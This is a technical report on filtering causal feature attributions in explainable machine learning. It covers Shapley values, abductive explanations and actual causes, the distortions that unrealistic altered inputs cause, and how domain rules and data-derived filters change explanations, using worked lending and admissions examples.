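# Filtering causal attributions in explainable machine learning: domain rules, data-derived filters and unrealistic inputs

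## What a causal attribution is and where a filter can act

A machine-learning model turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output, called a prediction. A feature might be an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel, and a prediction might be the probability that the applicant will default on a loan. Explainable machine learning is the study of how to make these predictions understandable, and much of it concerns attributions. An attribution describes how much each feature contributed to one prediction, either by giving every feature a score or by listing the features that count as causes. An attribution is causal if it is defined by how the output would change if the feature changed.

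A single prediction does not show what produced it. If a model gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, attributing that risk to his income makes sense only by comparison with another income he might have had. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) starts from the premise that how far a feature is responsible for an output depends on what the input should have been instead. An explanation method therefore changes some of the feature values, runs the model again and compares the outputs. Most models also cannot accept missing values, so a method that leaves out one of a network's five inputs must put another number in its place.

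Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this technique in 26 existing methods, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. Some methods replace a feature with a neutral value such as zero. Others average over many replacement values, and a few train a separate model for every subset of the features. Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing a case where it is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent.

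An altered input is an input with some of its values replaced. Because features tend to be correlated, replacing one feature's value and keeping the rest can produce a combination that never occurs, and the model's output there may have little relevance to the prediction being explained. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of an animal that belongs to the elephants' order and has wings. A filter is a test that keeps such inputs, or the conclusions that rest on them, out of the explanation.

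### Three kinds of attribution

One small classifier can illustrate all three definitions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of a previous application, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. The college admits him, and the question is which of his features were responsible.

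The Shapley value answers with scores. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together; here the players are the features. Imagine that someone reveals Greg's features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all the orders in which the features could appear. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the formula, which for a model with a set $D$ of $d$ features amounts to

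$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$S$ is the set of features already known when feature $i$ appears, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The scores add up to the difference between the actual prediction and $v(\emptyset)$, the prediction with nothing known. If all four features in the college example are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, the formula gives Greg's exam result about 0.47, his earlier application and his work experience about 0.06 each, and his grades about −0.03. These scores add up to 0.5625, the difference between Greg's prediction of 1 (certain admission) and the average admission rate of 0.4375.

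Everything difficult in this definition sits inside $v(S)$, because a method still has to fill in the unknown features. Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown features, treated as random. The interventional value function draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function draws them as the known ones make likely:

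$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Some works, including *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), use "marginal" for what this report calls interventional. The two functions agree in general only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. When the features are dependent, the gap can be large, and Janzing and colleagues give a simple example. A model takes two binary features and returns the first, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both values are equally common. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are as follows.

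| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The interventional scores are 1/2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The conditional scores are 1/4 for each. Computing the interventional scores requires running the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. The conditional scores can be computed without impossible inputs, but they give credit to the second feature, which the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues take this as proof that the conditional version is the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues see serious defects in both versions and call the choice a catch-22.

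A method's label does not reliably indicate which function it computes. KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm for estimating Shapley values, is defined conditionally, but Kumar and colleagues class it as interventional because it draws the unknown features independently of the known ones. It draws the unknown features together, so they fit each other. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method, draws each unknown feature separately, so the values may not fit each other or the known features.

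An abductive explanation is a set of features, without scores. It is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. In Marques-Silva's notation, $\kappa$ is the classifier, $\mathbf{v}$ the instance, $c$ its predicted class and $\mathbb{F}$ the space of all inputs, and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of features is sufficient if

$$\forall(\mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}).\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\rightarrow\bigl(\kappa(\mathbf{x})=c\bigr).$$

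It is an abductive explanation if, in addition, removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. Darwiche and Hirth call this a sufficient reason, and they find two for Greg: he passed the exam and has applied before, or he passed the exam and has work experience. The definition involves no sampling, but it still uses altered inputs, because the quantifier ranges over every combination of values in $\mathbb{F}$. A single impossible combination with a different prediction can therefore disqualify a set.

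Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause starts from the everyday idea that something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a bank that approves a mortgage only if the applicant passes the credit check and is a man. The bank turns Bob down because he has bad credit, and he would have received the loan if his credit had been good. Alice passes the credit check but is also turned down, and the cause of her denial is her gender. The full definition also allows the test to hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause, so that they cannot mask its effect. It requires that no smaller part of the cause pass the test alone. Stating these conditions formally requires a causal model.

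Greg's case shows how an actual cause differs from an abductive explanation. If the four features do not influence one another, his exam result is an actual cause of his admission. His work experience alone is not, because without it he would still have qualified as a repeat applicant. His work experience and his earlier application together are a cause, because he would not have been admitted if he had lacked both. One outcome can have several actual causes. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, found more than one minimal cause in 68.7 percent of the cases they tested. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) treats responsibility, a number for the strength of an actual cause, as a type of attribution score.

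### Two causal questions

When a model is involved, "What caused this?" can refer to the model's output or to the real-world outcome the model is meant to predict, and the literature often conflates the two. For example, a lender's model might raise the risk score of everyone in a certain postcode. The postcode is then a cause of the score, even if moving house would not make anyone more or less likely to repay.

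Janzing and colleagues give each feature two names, one for the real applicant's property and one for the number entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change the number without changing the applicant. The only causal fact needed for that experiment is that inputs determine the output, so how income, expenses and savings affect each other in a household does not matter. The interventional value function follows from this reading and takes its name from it.

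The philosopher Baron (2023) draws the same distinction in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*. He holds that an explanation should help people understand the model itself, which he separates from understanding the causal relations among the real features and from knowing what a person can change. But in practice, a rejected applicant who wants a better result needs to know both what drove the score and which of those factors she can change.

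Sarpong and Commey seem to contradict Janzing and colleagues by arguing that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted causally only under seldom-stated assumptions about how the data arose. Much of the conflict disappears when we specify which system each claim is about. Experimenting on a program's inputs shows what causes its outputs, but does not justify conclusions about households.

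*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) studies an intermediate case. The effect is an image classifier's output, but the candidate causes are features visible in the picture, such as the colour of a bird's wing or fluid around a lung on an X-ray, rather than the pixels that enter the network. These features can't be set directly as inputs, so attributing the output to them again requires assumptions about the world.

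From here on, a causal attribution means a claim about what caused the model's output. Filters complicate this because they bring knowledge about something else into the calculation, nearly always facts about the world, such as that elephants have no wings or that high expenses drain a bank account.

### Where a filter can act

A filter can act on the altered inputs before the model runs on them. In the earlier two-feature model, such a filter could reject every input in which the features differ. When only $x_2=1$ is known, an unfiltered method averages the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 1) and gets 1/2. The filter leaves only (1, 1), so the average becomes 1 and the scores change from 1/2 and 0 to 1/4 and 1/4, which are the conditional scores. The conditional value function is in effect a graded filter of this kind, because it excludes impossible inputs and gives improbable ones less weight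 in the average.

For abductive explanations, Marques-Silva writes the filter as a predicate $\mathcal{I}(\mathbf{x})$ that is true of the permitted inputs, and changes the end of the condition above from $\kappa(\mathbf{x})=c$ to $\mathcal{I}(\mathbf{x})\rightarrow\kappa(\mathbf{x})=c$. The guarantee now has to hold only for inputs that can occur. If everyone with work experience at Greg's college has passed the exam, work experience becomes a sufficient reason by itself, and that explanation no longer includes the exam. Yet the classifier still rejects everyone who fails the exam. Filters of this type therefore raise a serious question about whether the shorter explanation is better or only easier to accept.

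A filter can instead act on candidate causes, by deciding which features are eligible for credit. The simplest way is to declare them, as in the models that *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* describes, where the analyst marks some variables as being of causal interest and others as background. Sani and colleagues use an algorithm that draws a graph of the features and the prediction. An arrow from a feature to the prediction marks a cause, a two-headed arrow marks a feature that only shares a hidden common cause with the prediction, and a third symbol marks cases that cannot be determined from the data. If wing colour has a two-headed arrow, it is not counted as a cause, however strongly it correlates with the prediction.

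The effect of removing a feature on the others depends on the type of attribution. A search for actual causes tests each set of variables separately, so excluding one variable does not change the results for sets without it. Shapley scores must add up to a fixed total, so excluding a feature redistributes credit among the rest. Kumar and colleagues show that in a model with three features, two of them exact copies, leaving one copy out of the calculation changes the conditional scores of both the remaining copy and the unrelated third feature.

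Finally, a filter can act on finished scores. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) estimates the average causal effect of each feature on the model's output and includes in the attribution only the effects that differ significantly from zero. A cruder filter would delete every score below some threshold, or every score that an expert finds absurd.

Deleting a finished score is a much weaker operation than filtering the inputs, because it doesn't recompute anything. In the earlier example, both features had conditional scores of 1/4. If an analyst knows that the second feature is irrelevant and deletes its score, the first feature keeps 1/4, and half of the difference between the prediction and the average is not attributed to any feature. If she instead removes the second feature from the candidates before the calculation, the first receives the whole 1/2. Similarly,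 when impossible inputs have affected the scores, deleting one that looks wrong does not correct the others, which still depend on the model's outputs for inputs such as winged elephants.

### Where the test comes from

Filters also differ in where their test comes from. In a rule-based filter, people specify the test. It may be a logical constraint, such as the one about elephants, or a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes. Strobel and colleagues use such equations for a loan applicant: high expenses without a high income lead to negative cashflow, and negative cashflow without a guarantor leads to unsecured exposure. In a data-derived filter, the test is estimated from data. It may be a density that is low where examples are scarce, a conditional distribution of some features given others, or a rule that an algorithm has mined.

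That last item shows why origin and form need separate treatment. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts rules from a dataset with an optimising logic solver and uses them to shorten abductive explanations. Its rules imply, for instance, that an explanation can leave out a person's marital status whenever the relationship entry is "husband" or "wife". An expert could easily have written that rule, and anyone can check it. But the rule is justified by the dataset, which has to be trustworthy for the rule to hold, so by origin it belongs with the data-derived filters.

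Causal models are harder to classify as domain rules or data-derived filters because they can draw on both sources. Strobel and colleagues allow the model to come from domain knowledge or from an algorithm that learns the structure from observations, and assume in either case that it is correct. Sani and colleagues combine the two: statistical tests of independence produce most of their graph, but people choose its features and specify in advance that a prediction cannot cause the contents of the image. A filter built this way needs checking for both bad estimates and bad assumptions.

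No standard taxonomy of these filters seems to exist. Covert and colleagues classify explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they study and how they summarise the result. Sarpong and Commey use five mathematical choices, including the value function. Both schemes classify attribution methods, and filters appear in them, if at all, as a detail of how a method fills in missing values. This report's division of filters by where they act and where their tests come from is therefore provisional, and most of the papers it covers do not call their methods filters.

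## The out-of-distribution problem

Training constrains a model's output only on inputs that resemble the training examples, but the model still returns a number for any other input. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike anything the source of the training data would normally produce. Many of the altered inputs used to compute an attribution are OOD, and Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation".

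Some altered inputs are OOD because they contain a value that never appeared in training, such as a grey patch over part of a photograph. Others combine familiar values in impossible ways. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

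A different problem arises when the input being explained is itself OOD, as when a classifier trained on restaurant reviews receives a film review. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) studied this case with BERT, a language model, in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's confidence falls when they delete the words that an explanation ranks highest. They expected explanations to score worse on unfamiliar text, but many scores rose. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of the attribution method DeepLift rose from 0.16 on other Yelp reviews to 0.23 on film reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose by the same amount, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the explanations had probably not improved. They therefore recommend comparing every such score with a random baseline. The rest of this section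 is about ordinary inputs that become unrealistic only when altered.

### A score that depends on an impossible applicant

The following example and its arithmetic are original to this report. A lender's model takes two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant is employed ($E$) and whether she has a high salary ($S$). Nobody in the data has a high salary without a job, and the other three combinations are equally common.

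| $E$ | $S$ | Share of the data | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | $c$ |

The output $c$ could be any number from 0 to 1, because no training example bears on it.

Suppose an applicant has both a job and a high salary, and the lender wants interventional Shapley values for her prediction of 1. With nothing known, the method averages over whole applicants from the data and gets 1/3. When it knows only that she is employed, it draws her salary from all applicants, a third of whom have a high one, and again gets 1/3. When it knows only that her salary is high, it draws her employment from all applicants. Two thirds of those draws produce the real combination (1, 1), and one third produce the impossible (0, 1):

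$$v(\{S\})=\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot c=\frac{2+c}{3}.$$

With both features known, the value is 1. Two features can appear in two orders, so each score is the average of two movements:

$$\phi_E=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac13-\tfrac13\Bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac{2+c}{3}\Bigr)=\frac{1-c}{6},$$

$$\phi_S=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{2+c}{3}-\tfrac13\Bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac13\Bigr)=\frac12+\frac{c}{6}.$$

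The score for employment is 1/6 if $c$ is 0 and 0 if $c$ is 1, while the score for salary rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An applicant who cannot exist therefore determines whether the lender tells this applicant that her job counted in her favour. A method that draws every unknown feature separately is more affected, because the impossible combination also enters $v(\emptyset)$, and the score for employment falls from 2/9 to 0.

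Abductive explanations have the same weakness. If $c$ is 1, a high salary alone is sufficient for approval, but if $c$ is 0, the minimal sufficient set contains both features.

Each of these results accurately describes the model as a program. A model with $c=0$ requires both a job and a high salary, while a model with $c=1$ does not use employment, so their explanations should differ if they are meant to cover every possible input. For that reason, some researchers consider unrealistic inputs legitimate tests, a view that a later section examines. But the two models give the same output for every applicant the lender will ever see, so testing on real applicants could not distinguish them.

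The scores stay within narrow limits here only because $c$ is a probability. In a model that predicts an unbounded quantity, $c$ could be −11, and employment would then score 2 for a prediction of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues found something similar when they fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to the Boston Housing data, in which the average house value is about 22.5. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax feature a score of 448. The model predicted values near −1,000 for some of the altered versions of that house.

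This regression was the best of the three models on held-out data, where it explained about 92 percent of the variance. A random forest explained about 80 percent, but its importance scores were much less distorted. Accuracy on held-out data did not reveal the distortion, because those data contain only real houses.

### Permutation importance with correlated features

The clearest evidence on how models extrapolate comes from permutation importance, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows:

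$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr)-L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with a shuffled value for feature $j$, and $L$ is the loss, a measure of error. The result describes a whole dataset rather than one prediction. But shuffling a feature is equivalent to drawing its value independently of the other features, so it creates the same altered inputs as the interventional value function when one feature is unknown.

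Giles Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They generated outcomes from ten features:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\varepsilon.$$

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is small. The first five features have equal coefficients, so they should be equally important. In one version of the data all ten features are independent, and in another $x_1$ and $x_2$ are linked with a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained linear models, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 observations at a time.

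With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features as the coefficients imply. With the correlation, random forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models still gave the correct ranking because they have the same form as the equation that generated the data, so they extrapolate correctly. The regression for Boston houses shows that not every model built from linear terms does so.

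In a second simulation with weaker effects for $x_1$ and $x_2$, Hooker and Mentch varied the correlation and the sample size. Larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

To find the mechanism, they looked at an even simpler case, $y=x_1+\varepsilon$, in which a second feature $x_2$ has no effect but correlates strongly with $x_1$. The data lie along a diagonal, with nothing in the corners where one feature is high and the other low. A decision tree predicts the average outcome within a region, and a region that covers an empty corner must extend to the diagonal to include any data, reaching the high end in some trees and the low end in others. Changing $x_2$ alone moves a point into such a corner and changes the forest's prediction, so the irrelevant feature appears to matter. A hundred neural networks, by contrast,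 disagreed more and more as the inputs moved away from the data.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and confirmed only part of the result. Their random forests exaggerated the importance of the correlated features, but their neural networks gave scores close to those for independent features. The two teams used different software to train their networks, which may explain the difference. If so, the difference supports the general diagnosis, because the data do not determine how a network should behave in corners of the feature space with no observations.

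Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining. An analyst can drop the feature, train a new model on the rest and compare the errors. She can also shuffle the feature in the training data before training the new model, which makes the feature useless without requiring the model to extrapolate. A third option keeps the original model and draws the feature's new values conditionally on the other features, which requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) state in the subtitle of the paper's final version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, that variable importance requires at least one more model.

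These methods agreed in the simulation, apart from sampling noise, but they did not restore the ranking by coefficients. They moved $x_1$ and $x_2$ down the ranking. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that the new scores depend on the squared coefficient multiplied by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correlation lowers the correct score for $x_1$ under this definition from about 0.17 to 0.03, which is below the 0.04 for $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large.

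Retraining therefore measures how much information only a given feature supplies, rather than how strongly the model responds to that feature. Two features that carry the same information can both score close to zero, even if the model relies heavily on them. The best check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain.

They also compared the two approaches on hourly bicycle rental data. Temperature ranked high on the standard permutation measure and low after retraining. An analyst who used the standard measure to choose features might have kept temperature and discarded the year. However, nobody knows the true ranking for these data, and temperature may have scored low after retraining only because other features could stand in for it.

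### Retraining as a test of attributions

In image classification, researchers often evaluate an attribution method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy may fall because the deleted pixels were informative or merely because the damaged images are unlike the training data.

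Their alternative is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It ranks the pixels in every training and test image with the attribution method being evaluated and replaces a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network has learned what the grey areas look like, the replaced pixels probably carried information if accuracy still falls.

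In a control experiment, the researchers replaced a randomly chosen 90 percent of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Without retraining, the accuracy of the network ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. Networks that they trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 percent. Since a tenth of the pixels was enough for fairly accurate classification, most of the original drop came from the difference between the altered images and those used in training.

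When tested with retraining, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random at finding informative pixels. The study required a lot of computation, with 540 altered datasets and five networks for each. ROAR's inventors acknowledge a conceptual weakness, which is that the retrained network is not the one whose attributions they set out to evaluate. Redundant pixels also complicate the results, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that the benchmark persistently favours blurry attributions.

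### Why the random seed enters the explanation

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem but consider the usual argument too weak. They reply to Sara Hooker and colleagues that, for a single trained model, the cause of a drop in performance is unambiguous because replacing the features changed the prediction. The input might have produced a different output if it had been in-distribution, but that would require different training data and hence a different model.

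Their own argument concerns what people take an attribution to mean. It has four steps.

1. An attribution depends on the model's outputs on altered inputs.
2. People expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. Only the training data, and the way training acts on the model, should therefore influence it.
3. If the altered inputs are OOD, the training data do not settle the outputs. The model prior, meaning the tendencies a model has before it sees any data, and the random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training examples, have far more influence.
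4. The attribution therefore conveys information about the prior and the seed to readers who believe they are learning what the model learned.

Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To remove a word, an explanation method replaces it with a special mask symbol. Every altered input is then just that symbol, so every attribution depends on the model's output for it. If the symbol never appeared in the sentiment training data, the model cannot have learned that output from the data. The output plays the same role as $c$ in the lending example.

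The second step is the most open to dispute. Hase and colleagues propose it as the natural reading of the standard description of these methods, but they report no survey and concede that different groups may read attributions differently. An auditor who wants to know how a program treats any input it might receive, for example, could reasonably expect something else from an attribution.

The third step is a matter of degree, because random seeds also affect a network's outputs on familiar data, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments do not isolate how much an attribution changes from one seed to another, which they leave to future work. Hooker and Mentch's networks disagreed away from the data, which makes a large effect plausible, but the problem was small and simulated.

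### Choosing replacements and training on altered inputs

If OOD inputs distort attributions, one response is to remove features in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text, using BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model with different seeds, removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random, and measured accuracy. They treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less OOD for the model.

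The two best methods were replacing words with the mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to them. The better of the two beat the third-best method by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. In one comparison, replacing words with a vector of zeros did up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask symbol.

One method uses a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words and averages the classifier's predictions over them. It should produce the most realistic text, but surprisingly, it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This does not prove that plausible words are further out of distribution for a classifier than mask symbols, because a plausible word can also reduce accuracy by carrying misleading information. The comparison was also uneven, because the other four methods took a majority vote over ten random deletions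 per text, while this compute-intensive method had only one.

Hase and colleagues found that changing how the model was trained had a much larger effect than changing how removed words were replaced. In their counterfactual training, each text in a batch appears twice with the same label, once intact and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its words kept. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered texts and almost eliminated the differences between the four replacement methods they tested with it.

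The cost in ordinary accuracy was small. It averaged about 0.7 points over six text-classification datasets, as the following results from 2021 show.

| Dataset | Standard training, accuracy (%) | Counterfactual training, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 |

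Counterfactual training also made the explanations look worse. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues tried random subsets of words and kept those that best preserved the model's confidence. With standard training, the model was on average 1.5 points more confident on these fragments than on the full text. After counterfactual training, it was about 15 points less confident on the best fragments than on the full text. Hase and colleagues conclude that standard models make explanations look better than they are, because a search can easily find an unfamiliar fragment that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

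Counterfactual training has an advantage over ROAR because the model being explained is the one users rely on. However, it cannot help with a model already in use unless the owner is willing to retrain it. It also replaces an arbitrary influence on the model's outputs for altered texts with a chosen one, by training the model to give each fragment the original text's label. A fragment may retain only one word in twenty, and it receives that label whether or not the remaining words support it.

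### Later work on the problem

Later researchers have also tried changing the model. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Painting over the sky in a photograph may change the prediction even if the sky is irrelevant, because the painted image is out of distribution. Their method alternates between estimating which parts of each image are irrelevant and adjusting the model until removing those parts makes little difference. They argue that training a model to withstand many random deletions, as some earlier methods do, leads to low accuracy. Hase and colleagues measured small losses, which suggests that the effect depends on the task and the training procedure.

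*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) shows mathematically that poor calibration can bias common explanation methods. A model is poorly calibrated when its stated probabilities do not match how often its predictions are correct. If its confidence on altered inputs is unreliable, changes in that confidence do not reflect real changes in how likely each class is. Someone can also make a model behave differently on unrealistic queries than on real ones, so that its explanations are misleading.

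*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that covering unimportant regions of a medical scan systematically pushed a classifier towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible. An attribution method that relied on those outputs could credit the covered regions merely because covering them changed the prediction.

Choosing a better replacement value involves a trade-off. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared ways of blanking out parts of images and found that the ones that removed information most effectively also pushed the images out of distribution fastest. Gentler replacements kept the images more realistic but left more of the original information, so the model could still use features that the method was supposed to remove.

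The remaining option is to keep the model as it is and restrict the altered inputs to realistic ones. Sarpong and Commey regard this as the principled solution and cite methods that use a generative model to supply the replacement values. This again requires an extra model, and someone has to verify that the resulting inputs are realistic.

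## Filters written as domain rules

A domain rule such as "nobody has a high salary without a job" can change an explanation without changing the model. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees a prediction for all inputs that share them. Under the rule, the guarantee only has to hold for inputs that satisfy the rule. A sampling-based method can apply the same rule by discarding altered inputs that break it, or by not generating them.

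### From all inputs to permitted inputs

In Marques-Silva's notation, with $c_0$ for the predicted class, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of features is sufficient under the rules $\mathcal{I}$ if

$$\forall(\mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}).\ \Bigl[\mathcal{I}(\mathbf{x})\wedge\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\rightarrow\bigl(\kappa(\mathbf{x})=c_0\bigr).$$

Without $\mathcal{I}(\mathbf{x})$, this is the ordinary definition, and an abductive explanation is still a minimal sufficient set. The rules leave fewer inputs to check, so a set that was sufficient without them remains sufficient, and some smaller sets may become sufficient too.

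In the lending example, the abductive explanation for the approved applicant depended on $c$, the model's arbitrary output for the impossible applicant. The explanation was a high salary alone, $\{S\}$, if $c=1$, and a high salary and a job, $\{E,S\}$, if $c=0$. The rule "high salary implies employed" removes the impossible applicant from the check. A high salary then guarantees approval, so the explanation is $\{S\}$ for either value of $c$.

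The same rule fixes the Shapley values. The impossible applicant affected them only through $v(\{S\})$. Discarding her and rescaling the remaining probability to 1 changes $v(\{S\})$ from $(2+c)/3$ to 1, so that

$$\phi_E=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac13-\tfrac13\Bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,\qquad \phi_S=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac13\Bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac13\Bigr)=\tfrac23.$$

The arbitrary output no longer affects the scores, but a model that requires a job now gets the same scores as one that ignores employment. If $c=0$ and a clerk mistakenly records a high earner as unemployed, the model will reject her, and nothing in the filtered explanation indicates this.

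These scores differ from those of the conditional value function, although both avoid the impossible applicant. Given that an applicant has a job, the conditional function raises her chance of a high salary from 1/3 to 1/2, because half of the employed applicants have one. The rule excludes combinations but does not reweight the ones it permits.

LIME, which scores features by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered inputs, benefits in the same way. If all four combinations in the lending example count equally, the fitted weights are $(1-c)/2$ for employment and $(1+c)/2$ for salary. Without the impossible combination, the weights are 0 and 1. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black-Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of LIME in which the user writes a Boolean formula and the tool draws altered inputs only from those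 that satisfy it. Rejection sampling, which draws inputs as usual and discards those that violate the formula, would throw away nearly every draw when a rule excludes almost all inputs. The tool instead uses samplers from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. These samplers guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution.

### Rules that shorten explanations

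*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) treats a classifier under rules as a partial function, which returns yes or no for inputs that satisfy the rules and is undefined for all others. A sufficient reason for a prediction may cover any number of inputs that break the rules, as long as every permitted input it covers gets that same prediction.

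Their main example is a company that decides which computer science graduates to interview based on which of four courses they took: Logic ($L$), Knowledge Representation ($K$), Probability ($P$) and Artificial Intelligence ($A$). The classifier accepts students who took $K$ together with $L$ or $P$, and students who took $P$ and $A$ but not $L$. The university has three rules: every student must take $P$ or $L$, $A$ requires $P$, and $K$ requires $A$ or $L$. Nine of the sixteen possible course combinations satisfy all three rules, and the classifier accepts five of those nine.

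| Courses taken | Reasons without the rules | Reasons with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| P, A | not L, P and A | not L and A |
| K, P, A | not L, P and A; or K and P | not L and A; or K |
| L, K | L and K | K |
| L, K, P | L and K; or K and P | K |
| L, K, P, A | L and K; or K and P | K |

In the first row, $P$ drops out because anyone who took $A$ must also have taken $P$. In the other rows, $K$ alone becomes sufficient because its prerequisites ensure that the student has also taken $L$ or $P$. The strange condition "not $L$" remains because the classifier rejects students who took $L$, $P$ and $A$ but not $K$, and such students can exist. The rules remove conditions that matter only for impossible students, without hiding the classifier's odd treatment of students who can exist.

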